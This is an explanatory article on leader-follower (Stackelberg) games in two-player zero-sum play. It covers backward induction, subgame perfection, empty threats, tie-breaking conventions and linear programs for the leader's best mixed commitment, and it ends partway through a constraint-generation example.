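# Leader-Follower (Stackelberg) Games and Backward Induction in Two-Player Zero-Sum Play

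## What a leader-follower game is

A leader-follower game is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One player, the leader, makes a choice she cannot take back. The other, the follower, sees that choice and then makes his own. For example, a museum that fixes its guards' rounds for the year is a leader if a burglar can watch the rounds for a month before he picks a night to break in. Economists usually call this a "Stackelberg game", after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed a market of two firms this way in 1934.

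The leader-follower model applies to both partners and opponents. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses, so their payoffs always add up to zero. Two-player poker without a house fee is an example. Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a game whose payoffs always add up to some other constant is effectively equivalent, so a contest over a fixed prize can be treated as zero-sum too. If the payoffs need not add up to any constant, so that both players can gain or lose together, the game is general-sum.

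### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A payoff matrix is the most compact way to write down a two-player game. Here is a small one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 3 |

The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the follower pays the leader the number where they cross. If she picks Top and he picks Left, he pays her 4. She wants the number to be high, and he wants it to be low.

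The matrix needs only one number per cell because the game is zero-sum. A general two-player game needs two matrices, A for the row player's payoffs and B for the column player's. The survey chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* states the zero-sum condition as a<sub>ij</sub> + b<sub>ij</sub> = 0 for every row i and column j, so B is A with the signs flipped and doesn't need to be written out. By the usual textbook convention, which Bialas (2005) follows in the lecture notes *IE675 Game Theory*, the row player wins the entry and the column player loses it, so a negative entry is a loss for the row player. No entry in the matrix above is negative, so the follower can never gain. This doesn't affect the analysis, because subtracting the same amount from every cell would change his payoffs but not which column he prefers.

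A pure strategy is a single definite choice, such as Top. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as a coin toss between Top and Bottom. Players judge a mixed strategy by its expected, or average, payoff. If the leader tosses a fair coin, she gets 2.5 on average when the follower plays Left (half of 4 plus half of 1) and 1.5 when he plays Right. In general, if she plays the rows with probabilities x and he plays the columns with probabilities y, her expected payoff is the sum over all cells of x<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> y<sub>j</sub>, or xᵀAy in matrix notation.

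A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The follower's payoff is highest where the number in the matrix is smallest, so his best response to Top is Right, where he loses 0 instead of the 4 he would lose with Left. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is always the reply that hurts the leader most. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, point out that a player facing a rational opponent in such a game may as well assume that he is trying to hurt her as much as he can. They add that this assumption stops being reasonable once the players' interests partly coincide.

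A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Top and Left do not form one because the follower would rather switch to Right. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

The matrix above doesn't show who moves first or what the second player knows by then. To show this, game theorists draw a game tree. Each branching point, or node, belongs to a player, each branch is a move that player can make there, and each end point has a payoff. A subgame is the part of the tree from a given node onward, provided the players could play it as a game by itself. The whole game is also a subgame. In the standard definition, given in the glossary of *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012), a subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is still a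 Nash equilibrium when restricted to any subgame.

### What makes someone a leader

A leader-follower game has the same payoffs as the original matrix game but different timing. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, call it a leadership game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the second player chooses a best reply to it.

The leader must be unable to go back on her choice. Conitzer calls the commitment "absolute", and an announcement alone is not enough. Suppose the leader only says she will play Bottom. A follower who believed her would play Left and expect to lose 1. But against Left she does better with Top, which gives her 4, so she has a reason to break her word. The follower can see this too, so he has no reason to believe her.

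The follower must also see the leader's commitment before he chooses. If she commits by locking her choice in a safe that he cannot look into, he is in the same position as if both were choosing at once. He must not already have made a commitment of his own. If he had committed to Left the day before, and she knew it, he would be the leader.

The model also assumes that the follower best-responds. This assumption is nearly harmless in zero-sum play, though it is shaky in many models because the leader has to rely on the follower's competence. If the follower makes a mistake, he pays more than he had to and the leader receives the difference, so a commitment she chose with a perfect opponent in mind guarantees her at least as much against a weaker one. Ties don't hurt her either, because two columns that are equally good for him give her the same payoff. In a general-sum game, the follower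 can be indifferent between two replies while the leader cares a great deal which he picks. Leonardos and Melolidakis list this as one of the two main objections to the leader-follower approach in general-sum games.

Last, the leader has to know the matrix, that the follower will see her move before he chooses, and how he will choose. Without that knowledge, she would move first but could not plan around his reply.

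Formally, the leader's strategy is a single choice x, while the follower's is a function f that assigns a reply f(x) to every x the leader might commit to, including those she will never choose. Leonardos and Melolidakis keep the payoffs of the original game but replace the follower's choice with f(x), so the leader receives xᵀAf(x). A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower best-responds to every commitment, and the follower's response.

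The definition takes the roles of leader and follower as given, which is the other objection that Leonardos and Melolidakis raise. They discuss a 1993 attempt by Hamilton and Slutsky to derive the order of play from the model by adding a stage before the game, but doubt that this resolves the problem, since the extra stage brings its own rules and assumptions. Sometimes the situation determines the order, as with the museum, which has guards to schedule whether or not a burglar exists yet.

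### Three timings and their trees

"Moving first" can mean two different things, and people often confuse both with moving at the same time. All three cases use the same matrix, but they differ in how much the column player knows when he chooses. The leader's payoff in the four-cell game depends on that knowledge.

In simultaneous play, the row player and the column player each choose without knowing the other's choice, so neither leads. They can choose at different times, for example by sealing their choices in envelopes that are opened together.

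```
                  Row player
                 /          \
              Top            Bottom
              /                  \
     Column player - - - - - Column player
         /    \                 /    \
      Left   Right           Left   Right
       4       0               1       3
```

The dashed line joins two nodes that the column player cannot tell apart, so he has to choose the same column at both. For the same reason, neither node starts a subgame. The players could not play the lower left part of the tree by itself, because the column player would not know that he was in it. The only subgame is the whole game. One could equally well draw the column player at the top and the row player below, with the dashed line joining the row player's nodes.

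In pure commitment the leader picks a row and the follower sees which.

```
                    Leader
                 /          \
              Top            Bottom
              /                  \
         Follower              Follower
         /    \                 /    \
      Left   Right           Left   Right
       4       0               1       3
```

The tree is the same as before, but without the dashed line. The follower now knows whether the leader played Top or Bottom, so each of his nodes starts its own subgame. He still chooses between two columns, but he has four strategies: always Left, always Right, "copy" (Left after Top, Right after Bottom) and the reverse (Right after Top, Left after Bottom). Only the first two exist in simultaneous play.

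In mixed commitment, the leader commits to probabilities over the rows. The follower sees these probabilities before choosing a column, but sees which row is drawn only afterward. Students easily confuse this with pure commitment. According to the lecture slides for CS221, a Stanford course on artificial intelligence, revealing a particular action would amount to choosing a pure strategy.

```
                              Leader
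          /            /         |         \            \
   Top for sure      ...     half, half     ...    Bottom for sure
         |                       |                       |
     Follower                Follower                Follower
      /    \                  /    \                  /    \
   Left   Right            Left   Right            Left   Right
    4       0              2.5     1.5               1       3
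```

The numbers at the bottom are now averages over the hidden draw. The follower has only Left and Right below each node. He could also randomize between them, but this wouldn't help him. Once the leader's probabilities are fixed, each column has a definite average cost, and a mixture of the two can't have a lower average cost than the better column.

The dots stand for all the other probabilities. As Conitzer observes, the first node of this tree has infinitely many children, one for every mixed strategy, and each child starts a subgame. Two branches and a coin toss can't replace them if the leader tosses the coin and then commits to the row it picks, because the follower sees how the toss came out. In the four-cell game he would answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, losing 0 or 1, which is 0.5 on average. If the leader commits to the same fair coin and keeps the toss hidden, he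 must pick one column for both cases. His better choice, Right, loses him 1.5 on average, so the leader gets three times as much from the same probabilities. With a visible toss, she can never do better than committing to her best row, because the toss gives her an average of what the separate rows would bring.

No one can write out an infinite tree in full, on paper or in a computer's memory. One could keep only a finite sample of the commitments, such as those with probabilities in whole hundredths, but the answer would then be approximate. This sample has 101 branches with two rows and more than four trillion with ten, and by Conitzer's formula the number grows exponentially with the number of rows. The drawing has a left-to-right order only because the example has two rows, which makes each mixed strategy a single number between 0 and 1. With three rows, each mixed strategy is a point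 in a triangle, and the branches have no natural order.

Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would treat pure commitment as a different game from simultaneous play, with a new tree to which ordinary subgame perfect equilibrium applies. He accepts that this is correct, for mixed commitment too. He still thinks it worth studying the best mixed commitment directly on the matrix, as a solution in its own right, because the matrix is finite while the tree for mixed commitment is infinite, and because the tree makes it hard to see that the leader's branches are all mixtures of the same few rows. Both views describe the same play, but pure commitment is easiest to follow on a tree and mixed commitment on the matrix.

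### Two origins

Stackelberg's book, *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, first appeared in English in 2011, as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, more than seventy-five years after the original. In 1838, Augustin Cournot had modeled markets with two sellers, each of which takes the other's output as given. Stackelberg asked what happens when one seller sets its output knowing that the other will adjust to it. He called that seller's place in the market the "position of independence". The word "follower" comes partly from translation. Stackelberg described the dependent seller's behavior with the verb *sich richten*, which the economist Wassily Leontief, an early reviewer of the book, translated as "to follow". Damien Bazin, Lynn Urch and Rowland Hill, who translated the full book, preferred the more literal "to orientate oneself", which has not caught on.

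Stackelberg's game is general-sum because both sellers in the market benefit from a high price, and the seller who commits first can gain a good deal by doing so. The economist Eric Maskin, in a comment on the translation of von Stackelberg, credits the model with anticipating subgame perfect equilibrium by many years.

The zero-sum version has a separate history, which Leonardos and Melolidakis trace. In the 1920s Émile Borel and John von Neumann were both trying to define what it means to play a two-player zero-sum game well. A player cannot simply maximise a payoff that also depends on someone else's choice, so they settled on the best of the worst outcomes, which is the most a player can secure whatever the opponent does. To justify this idea, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced two auxiliary games in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In the "minorant" game the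 first player chooses before the second, who knows that choice. In the "majorant" game the order is reversed. They used these games because the "best way of playing" has "a clear meaning" in each, not because people really play this way. The player who moves second only has to pick the best reply, and the player who moves first can work out that reply in advance.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern carried out this construction first with pure strategies and later with mixed ones, where the second player knows the first player's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. These two versions are now called pure and mixed commitment. In the four-cell matrix, the row player leads in the minorant game. In the majorant game, the column player leads, revealing his column or his probabilities before she picks a row. The names reflect that she can do no better in the minorant game than in the original,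 and no worse in the majorant.

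## Solving a two-step game backwards

Backward induction solves a game by finding the best last move first and working back to the start. When the leader commits to a row and the follower replies, the leader has to work out the follower's best reply to each row before choosing her own move. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes a player who works out what the players will rationally do after each action open to her, then chooses the action that leads to the outcome she likes best.

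In the matrix game with rows (4, 0) and (1, 3), the leader picks a row to maximize her payoff, and the follower sees her choice and picks a column to minimize it. He answers Top with Right, which gives the leader 0, and Bottom with Left, which gives her 1. The leader can therefore replace each of the follower's decision nodes with the payoff she will get there.

```
        Leader
       /      \
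    Top      Bottom
     0          1
```

She picks Bottom and gets 1. Even if the 4 in the top row were 400, she would still avoid Top, because the follower would still answer with Right.

Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, present the method as a short algorithm. It picks any node whose branches all end the game, finds the branch that is best for the player who moves there, copies that branch's payoffs up to the node and deletes the node's branches. It repeats this until only the starting node is left. The rows don't depend on each other, so they can be treated in any order.

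For a matrix of any size, the follower answers row i with the column that has the smallest entry in that row, which leaves the leader min<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>. She picks the row where this number is largest, so she gets

max<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>.

The follower moves last, so the inner operation is the follower's minimum over the leader's payoffs in each row. The leader chooses the row where this minimum is largest. That largest minimum is the maximin value in pure strategies, the most the leader can guarantee with a single row. Finding it in a ten-by-ten payoff matrix requires checking each of the 100 entries once.

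### The follower's plan

When both play well, the leader chooses Bottom and the follower replies Left. The solution also has to include the follower's reply to Top, because that reply is why the leader avoids Top. The follower's strategy must therefore cover every row. Osborne compares such a strategy to a contingency plan. An agent given this strategy would know how to play for the follower whatever the leader did.

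When the follower chooses among plans, the sequential game can be written as an ordinary matrix whose columns are his four plans. As before, "reverse" means Right after Top and Left after Bottom.

| | Always Left | Copy | Reverse | Always Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

This matrix has a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. In a zero-sum matrix, the entry at a saddle point is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. Here it is the 1 in the third column, where the leader plays Bottom and the follower plays reverse. The follower also loses only 1 by playing Always Left against Bottom, but the leader would then switch to Top and get 4.

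*Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* notes that the entry at a saddle point equals both the largest row minimum and the smallest column maximum. Here the row minima are 0 and 1, and the column maxima are 4, 4, 1 and 3, so both values are 1. The original two-by-two matrix has the same row minima, but its column maxima are 4 and 3. It has no saddle point because its largest row minimum is 1 and its smallest column maximum is 3.

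The larger matrix has a saddle point because the follower has a plan for every combination of replies, including one that picks the smallest entry in each row. That plan's column holds all the row minima, and the largest of these is a saddle point. The same construction works for any finite matrix, so a zero-sum game with pure commitment always has a solution without randomness.

Apt and Simon use matching pennies to illustrate what changes when players move in turn. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Played simultaneously, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the player who wants a match goes first, the second player plans to show the opposite side, and he wins. The game then has two equilibria in pure strategies, one for each side she might show, and she loses in both.

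The matrix of plans grows fast. A follower with ten columns who faces ten rows has ten billion plans. Backward induction finds his best plan one row at a time, so it doesn't need the matrix.

### Empty threats

The sequential game has other equilibria besides Bottom and reverse. Suppose the follower still answers Bottom with Left, but plans to answer Top with Left with probability p and with Right otherwise. Top would then give the leader 4p on average and Bottom would give her 1, so Bottom is a best response as long as p is at most 1/4. The follower loses 1 when the leader plays Bottom, which is the least he can lose against that move, so he has no reason to change his plan either. Each p from 0 to 1/4 therefore gives a Nash equilibrium.

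If p is above 0, though, the plan contains a mistake. If the leader played Top, the follower would lose 4p on average, when he could lose nothing by playing Right. The plan still passes the test for a Nash equilibrium because she never plays Top. Subgame perfection rules it out because it requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, and only p = 0 gives one in the subgame after Top.

Osborne shows that in a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is already optimal in every subgame that the players reach, so subgame perfection only adds the requirement of optimal play in the subgames they don't reach. Apt and Simon prove that backward induction finds exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of a finite game, provided one follows up every tied choice.

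Osborne explains why replies that never happen matter by imagining people who play the game many times and occasionally slip or experiment. If the leader slips and plays Top, the follower has a chance to learn that Left is a bad reply to that move.

In games that are not zero-sum, a player can change the result by planning a reply that he would not want to carry out. In Osborne's example, a challenger decides whether to enter a market with one incumbent firm. If she stays out, she gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If she enters, he can acquiesce, which gives her 2 and him 1, or fight, which gives both 0. Under backward induction, she enters and he acquiesces. But there is a second Nash equilibrium, in which he plans to fight and she stays out, so she gets 1 instead of 2. As long as she believes him, he never has to fight, so the plan does not lower his payoff. Such a plan is called an empty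 threat.

In a zero-sum game, the follower can't gain from a threat he wouldn't want to carry out, because any reply that hurts the leader benefits him. When he plans his replies, he can only go wrong by giving her more than he has to. In the four-cell game, doing so after Top doesn't give her a reason to play it as long as p is at most 1/4. If p is larger, she would play Top, and the pair of strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

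The leader gets 1 in all these equilibria, because all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game give her the same payoff. To prove this, write u(x, y) for her payoff when she plays x and he plays y, and let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because, in the first equilibrium, she can't gain by switching from x to x′. The second holds because, in the second equilibrium, he can't lower her payoff by switching from y′ to y. So the first equilibrium gives her at least as much as the second. Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

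The argument uses only the definition of an equilibrium, so it works for mixed strategies and for sequential games. Backward induction always gives an equilibrium with payoff max<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>, so every equilibrium of the sequential game has that payoff. The second inequality fails in the market game because the incumbent tries to raise his own payoff, which is not the same as lowering hers.

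### Ties

Ties can give a zero-sum game several subgame perfect equilibria. For example, if the bottom row were (1, 1) instead of (1, 3), the follower would be indifferent between his two replies to Bottom. But the leader would get 1 either way, so she doesn't need to know which reply he would choose.

Apt and Simon explain that all subgame perfect equilibria of a finite game give the same payoffs if the game meets a condition called "transference of decisionmaker indifference". The condition holds if, whenever one player is indifferent between two of his strategies, all the other players are too. Every zero-sum game meets it, and so does every strictly competitive game, in which two players rank the outcomes in opposite order even if their payoffs don't add up to zero.

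Backward induction may not give a unique answer when the second player is indifferent between moves. In the market game, Osborne raises the incumbent's payoff for fighting from 0 to 1, so that he is indifferent between fighting and giving way once the challenger has entered. She now gets 2 from entering if he gives way and 0 if he fights, while staying out gives her 1. Both equilibria are therefore subgame perfect.

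To get a definite answer, game theorists add a convention about ties. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, give the two standard ones. In a strong, or optimistic, Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. In a weak, or pessimistic, one he breaks them against her. If a<sub>ij</sub> is the leader's payoff and R(i) is the set of the follower's best responses to row i, then a leader who commits to a row gets

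- strong: max<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j in R(i)</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>
- weak: max<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j in R(i)</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>

In the changed market game, the challenger gets 2 under the strong convention and 1 under the weak one. In a zero-sum game, every column in R(i) has the same entry in row i, the smallest in that row, so both formulas reduce to max<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>.

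Bulinski and colleagues report that the strong convention is now standard among researchers who compute equilibria, partly because it is easier to work with. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, find it reasonable with one follower, who loses nothing by breaking ties in the leader's favor. They doubt it with several followers, because the followers must settle on an equilibrium among themselves and may all want to avoid the one the leader prefers.

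Bulinski and colleagues prove that for almost all follower payoffs, each pure commitment has a single best response. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, ties occur with probability zero. Ties are more likely in games whose payoffs are round numbers, or just win, lose and draw. The result also doesn't cover a leader who randomizes, since she may do best at exactly the probabilities that make the follower indifferent.

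Ties among the follower's best responses can make moving first a disadvantage in a general-sum game. One of Osborne's exercises is to show that if the follower has a single best response to every action, the leader gets at least as much as in any pure-strategy equilibrium of the simultaneous game. With ties, the leader may get less than in every such equilibrium. In the small example below, the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

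| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

When both players move at the same time, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives the leader 2. If she moves first and the follower would answer Top with Right, which gives him the same payoff as Left, her best choice is Bottom, and she gets 1.

### Infinitely many actions

A finite matrix always has a solution, because each row has a smallest entry and one of those entries is the largest. With infinitely many actions, there may be no solution. In Osborne's example, a single player names any number less than 1 and receives it. She has no best choice, because there is always a larger number still below 1. The same thing happens in a zero-sum game where the follower must pay whatever number the leader names. The leader can get as close to 1 as she likes but can't reach it.

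A solution exists if both players choose from compact sets and the payoff is continuous. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and has no missing endpoints. A continuous function on a compact set has a smallest value, so the follower has a best reply to every choice x. Let m(x) be the leader's payoff after that reply. A small change in x changes her payoff only slightly, with the same small bound for every reply, so the smallest payoff, m(x), also changes only slightly. This makes m continuous, so on the leader's compact set it has a largest value, which is her payoff in the solution.

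The follower's reply may still jump as x changes. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1 and the payoff is y(1 − 2x). The follower picks y = 0 when x is below 1/2 and y = 1 when x is above it. But the resulting payoff m(x) is continuous. It stays at 0 up to x = 1/2 and then falls steadily to −1 at x = 1.

In a general-sum game, the leader's payoff can jump when the follower's reply does. Apt and Simon discuss the ultimatum game, in which the first player proposes to keep x percent of some good and the second accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing. If x must be a whole number, the game has two subgame perfect equilibria. The strong convention selects the one in which the first player asks for 100 and the second accepts despite gaining nothing. The weak convention selects the other, in which the second player would reject 100, so the first asks for 99.

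If x can be any number from 0 to 100, the strong solution is still 100. But there is no weak solution, because he accepts every demand below 100 and rejects 100. Whatever accepted demand she makes, she could have asked for slightly more. Mixed commitment can cause the same problem even in a finite general-sum game, because the leader then chooses from a continuous range of probabilities. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, shows that finite games with mixed commitment always have an optimistic equilibrium, even if the players weigh risk in their own ways, but may not have a pessimistic one. In a zero-sum game with compact sets and a continuous payoff, both conventions give the same m(x), so the weak solution exists too.

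## Best responses as constraints on a randomising leader

In the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (1, 3), a leader who commits to a row gets at most 1. She can do better by committing to probabilities and hiding which row is drawn. Backward induction still applies. She works out the follower's reply to each mixture, then picks the mixture that gives her the most. Because there are infinitely many mixtures, she can't check them one by one, as she did the rows, so she writes the follower's best reply into her own problem as a constraint.

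Let x<sub>i</sub> be the probability she gives to row i, a<sub>ij</sub> her payoff and b<sub>ij</sub> the follower's. Her problem is to

- maximize Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> over all mixtures x and all columns j,
- subject to j being a column that maximizes Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> b<sub>ik</sub> over all columns k.

This is a two-level problem because the condition that the follower's column be a best response is itself a maximization problem. The leader can select only a column that the follower would choose himself. If several such columns tie, she may select the one she prefers under the strong convention for ties.

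### One program for each column

Column j is a best response if it gives the follower at least as much as every other column k:

Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> b<sub>ij</sub> ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> b<sub>ik</sub>.

These inequalities are the best-response constraints. Once j is fixed, each side is a sum of known numbers multiplied by unknown probabilities, and so is the leader's payoff. The leader therefore maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

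In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that uses best responses as constraints. For each of the follower's columns, it finds the mixture that gives the leader the highest payoff among all mixtures to which that column is a best response. It then keeps the best of these mixtures. The method always finds the best commitment, because the follower has a pure best response to that commitment, which is therefore among the mixtures considered for that column.

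In the four-cell game, let p be the probability of Top. The leader gets 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average if the follower plays Left, and 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p if he plays Right. He wants the smaller number, so the two programs are

- Left: maximize 1 + 3p, subject to 1 + 3p ≤ 3 − 3p
- Right: maximize 3 − 3p, subject to 3 − 3p ≤ 1 + 3p

with p between 0 and 1 in both. The constraint in the Left program reduces to p ≤ 1/3. Her payoff against Left rises with p, so she goes as far as the constraint allows, to p = 1/3, and gets 2. The constraint in the Right program reduces to p ≥ 1/3. Her payoff against Right falls as p rises, so she again stops at 1/3 and gets 2. Either way, her best commitment is to play Top a third of the time, which doubles what she gets from her best row.

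Some programs have no solution. Suppose the follower had a third column in which he lost 5 in both rows. He never loses more than 4 by playing Left, so the third column is never a best response, and no p meets its constraints. The method skips such columns. At least one program always has a solution, since the follower has a best response to every mixture.

If the follower has n columns, finding the leader's best mixed commitment requires solving n linear programs, each with one unknown per row. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that a computer can solve a linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Conitzer points out that a computer can therefore find the best mixed commitment in polynomial time too.

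### Zero-sum games need only one program

In a zero-sum game, b<sub>ij</sub> = −a<sub>ij</sub>, so the best-response constraints turn into

Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ik</sub> for every column k.

When the leader plays a mixture x, column j is a best response exactly when it gives her m(x), the smallest of her payoffs against the columns. The program for column j allows only mixtures to which j is a best response, so each of them gives her m(x). Every mixture is allowed by at least one program, because some column must give the smallest payoff. The best result over all n programs is therefore the largest value of m(x) over all mixtures, which makes the separate programs unnecessary.

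A single linear program finds that value. It has one extra unknown, v:

- maximize v
- subject to v ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> for every column j,
- and the x<sub>i</sub> are probabilities that add up to 1.

For a given mixture x, the largest v that is at most the leader's expected payoff against every column is m(x), so choosing x and v together to maximize v gives the same answer as the n programs. The problem doesn't need to include the follower's decision, because the constraint for his best column is the one that limits v.

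This is the maximin program, and v is the maximin value in mixed strategies. In a general-sum game, the program still gives the most the leader can guarantee, but the follower's best response might not minimise her payoff, so another commitment could give her more.

For the four-cell game, with x<sub>1</sub> for Top and x<sub>2</sub> for Bottom, the program is to maximize v subject to

- v ≤ 4x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> (Left)
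- v ≤ 3x<sub>2</sub> (Right)
- x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> = 1, and neither is negative.

Here are the two lines, with p = x<sub>1</sub>. L marks her payoff against Left and R her payoff against Right.

```
 4 |                                    L
   |                              L
 3 |R                       L
   |      R           L
 2 |            X
   |      L           R
 1 |L                       R
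   |                              R
 0 |                                    R
   +-------------------------------------
    0          1/3         2/3          1    p
```

For every p, the follower picks the lower line, so the leader's payoff rises along the L's from 1 to 2, peaks at X where the lines cross, and then falls along the R's to 0. The ends of the graph are the two pure commitments, which give her 1 and 0.

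*Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* has a version of the program without v. If v is positive, every constraint can be divided by it. The new unknowns q<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub>/v add up to 1/v, so maximizing v means minimizing their sum. In the example, this means minimizing q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> subject to 4q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1 and 3q<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1. The solution is q<sub>1</sub> = 1/6 and q<sub>2</sub> = 1/3. They add up to 1/2, so v is 2, and multiplying by 2 gives the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. If v might not be positive, adding the same large enough number to every cell makes it positive without changing the best mixture.

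### Why the follower ends up indifferent

At p = 1/3, the follower loses 2 whichever column he picks. His indifference is a result of the leader maximising her own payoff, not her aim. When p is below 1/3, he plays Left, and she gains by playing Top more often. When p is above 1/3, he plays Right, and she gains by playing Top less often. Her payoff is therefore highest at p = 1/3, where his best reply changes.

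The follower needn't be indifferent if the leader's best commitment is a single row. For example, suppose her payoffs are (2, 3) in Top and (1, 4) in Bottom, and she plays Top with probability p. Her guaranteed payoff is 1 + p, which rises with p, so she chooses the largest possible value, p = 1. The follower then strictly prefers Left, where he loses 2 instead of 3, and (Top, Left) is a saddle point.

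A larger example from *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* has both ties and unused columns. The leader picks one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. The follower guesses, hears "high" or "low" after each wrong guess, and pays her the number of guesses he needed. He has five sensible plans, which differ in the order of his guesses. Under plan C, he guesses 2 and then knows the card.

| | A: 1, 2, 3 | B: 1, 3, 2 | C: 2 | D: 3, 1, 2 | E: 3, 2, 1 |
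|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Card 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Card 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A leader who commits to one card gets 1. Her best mixture puts probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 on three rows and gives her 9/5. Against it, the follower has three tied best replies, plans B, C and D. He loses 9/5 with any of them and 2 with A or E.

Lloyd Shapley and Roger Snow proved in 1950 that this pattern is general. If a zero-sum game has a nonzero value, and an optimal mixture is not an average of two other optimal mixtures, then at least as many columns tie for best reply as there are rows in the mixture. The mixture is the solution of linear equations that set those columns' payoffs equal. A finite matrix has finitely many square blocks of rows and columns, so there are only finitely many such mixtures, and if the payoffs are rational numbers, so are the probabilities.

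### A single program for general-sum games

Without opposed payoffs, the worst column for the leader is no longer the follower's best, and merging the n programs takes a different idea. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, give every cell of the matrix its own unknown z<sub>ij</sub>, the probability that the leader draws that cell. They then

- maximize Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> z<sub>ij</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>
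- subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>ij</sub> b<sub>ij</sub> ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>ij</sub> b<sub>ik</sub> for every pair of columns j and k,
- and the z<sub>ij</sub> are probabilities that add up to 1.

One can read this as a more general kind of commitment. The leader draws a cell, plays its row and advises the follower to play its column, without telling him the row. The constraints ensure that following the advice is a best response for him, given what he can infer from it about her row.

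Such advice never helps the leader in a two-player game. Suppose a solution sometimes advises one column and sometimes another. One of the two gives her an average payoff at least as high as the other, so she can move all the probability to that column, scaling up its cells in proportion, without lowering her payoff. The constraints for that column still hold, because scaling multiplies both sides by the same number, and the constraints for the abandoned column become 0 ≥ 0. There is therefore always an optimal solution with only one piece of advice, and it is a solution of one of the 2006 programs. In the four-cell game, for example, she gets 2 whether she always advises Left, always advises Right or picks the advice by coin toss, as long as she plays Top a third of the time in each case.

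Conitzer and Korzhyk timed the two approaches on 50 randomly generated 50-by-50 games of each type. The single program was generally faster, and they suggest that this is because a solver given the whole problem can quickly drop columns that are clearly worse. It was slower only on random zero-sum games, where the maximin program can replace both methods and has only 51 unknowns, compared with 2,500 in the single program. In preliminary runs on larger games, the single program scaled poorly, and they suspect that it needs too much memory.

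### Why a grid of mixtures doesn't work

If the leader considers only probabilities in whole hundredths, her best p in the four-cell game is 0.33, which gives her 1.99 instead of 2. In any zero-sum game, a finer grid makes this loss as small as one likes because m(x) is continuous.

The trouble is the size of the grid. For probabilities in multiples of 1/N, Conitzer counts its points by imagining N identical balls, each worth 1/N, that one drops into m bins, one for each row. The number of ways to do this is the binomial coefficient

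(N + m − 1) choose (m − 1).

With N = 100, that makes 5,151 mixtures for three rows and more than 10<sup>39</sup> for fifty. Solving the maximin program for a game with fifty rows would give the exact answer almost at once. A solver can ignore nearly all of the mixtures because the payoffs are linear, so an optimum always lies at a corner where several constraints meet.

### Adding replies one at a time

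The maximin program requires a full list of the follower's columns, but many games have too many to list. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, study police who place checkpoints on roads and an attacker who picks a route to a target. A toy network of 20 junctions, each linked directly to every other, has about two billion ways to place five checkpoints and about 10<sup>18</sup> routes.

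Most of those columns don't affect the solution, because only a few constraints limit v at the optimum. Constraint generation finds these constraints iteratively. The leader solves the maximin program with a handful of columns, then finds the follower's best response to her mixture among all his columns. If that response gives her less than v, she adds its column to the program and solves again. She stops when it gives her at least v, because then every column does and her solution is exact.

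Here is the method on the card game, starting with plan A alone.

| Round | Plans in the program | Mixture over cards 1, 2, 3 | v | His best plan | Her payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | D | 1 |
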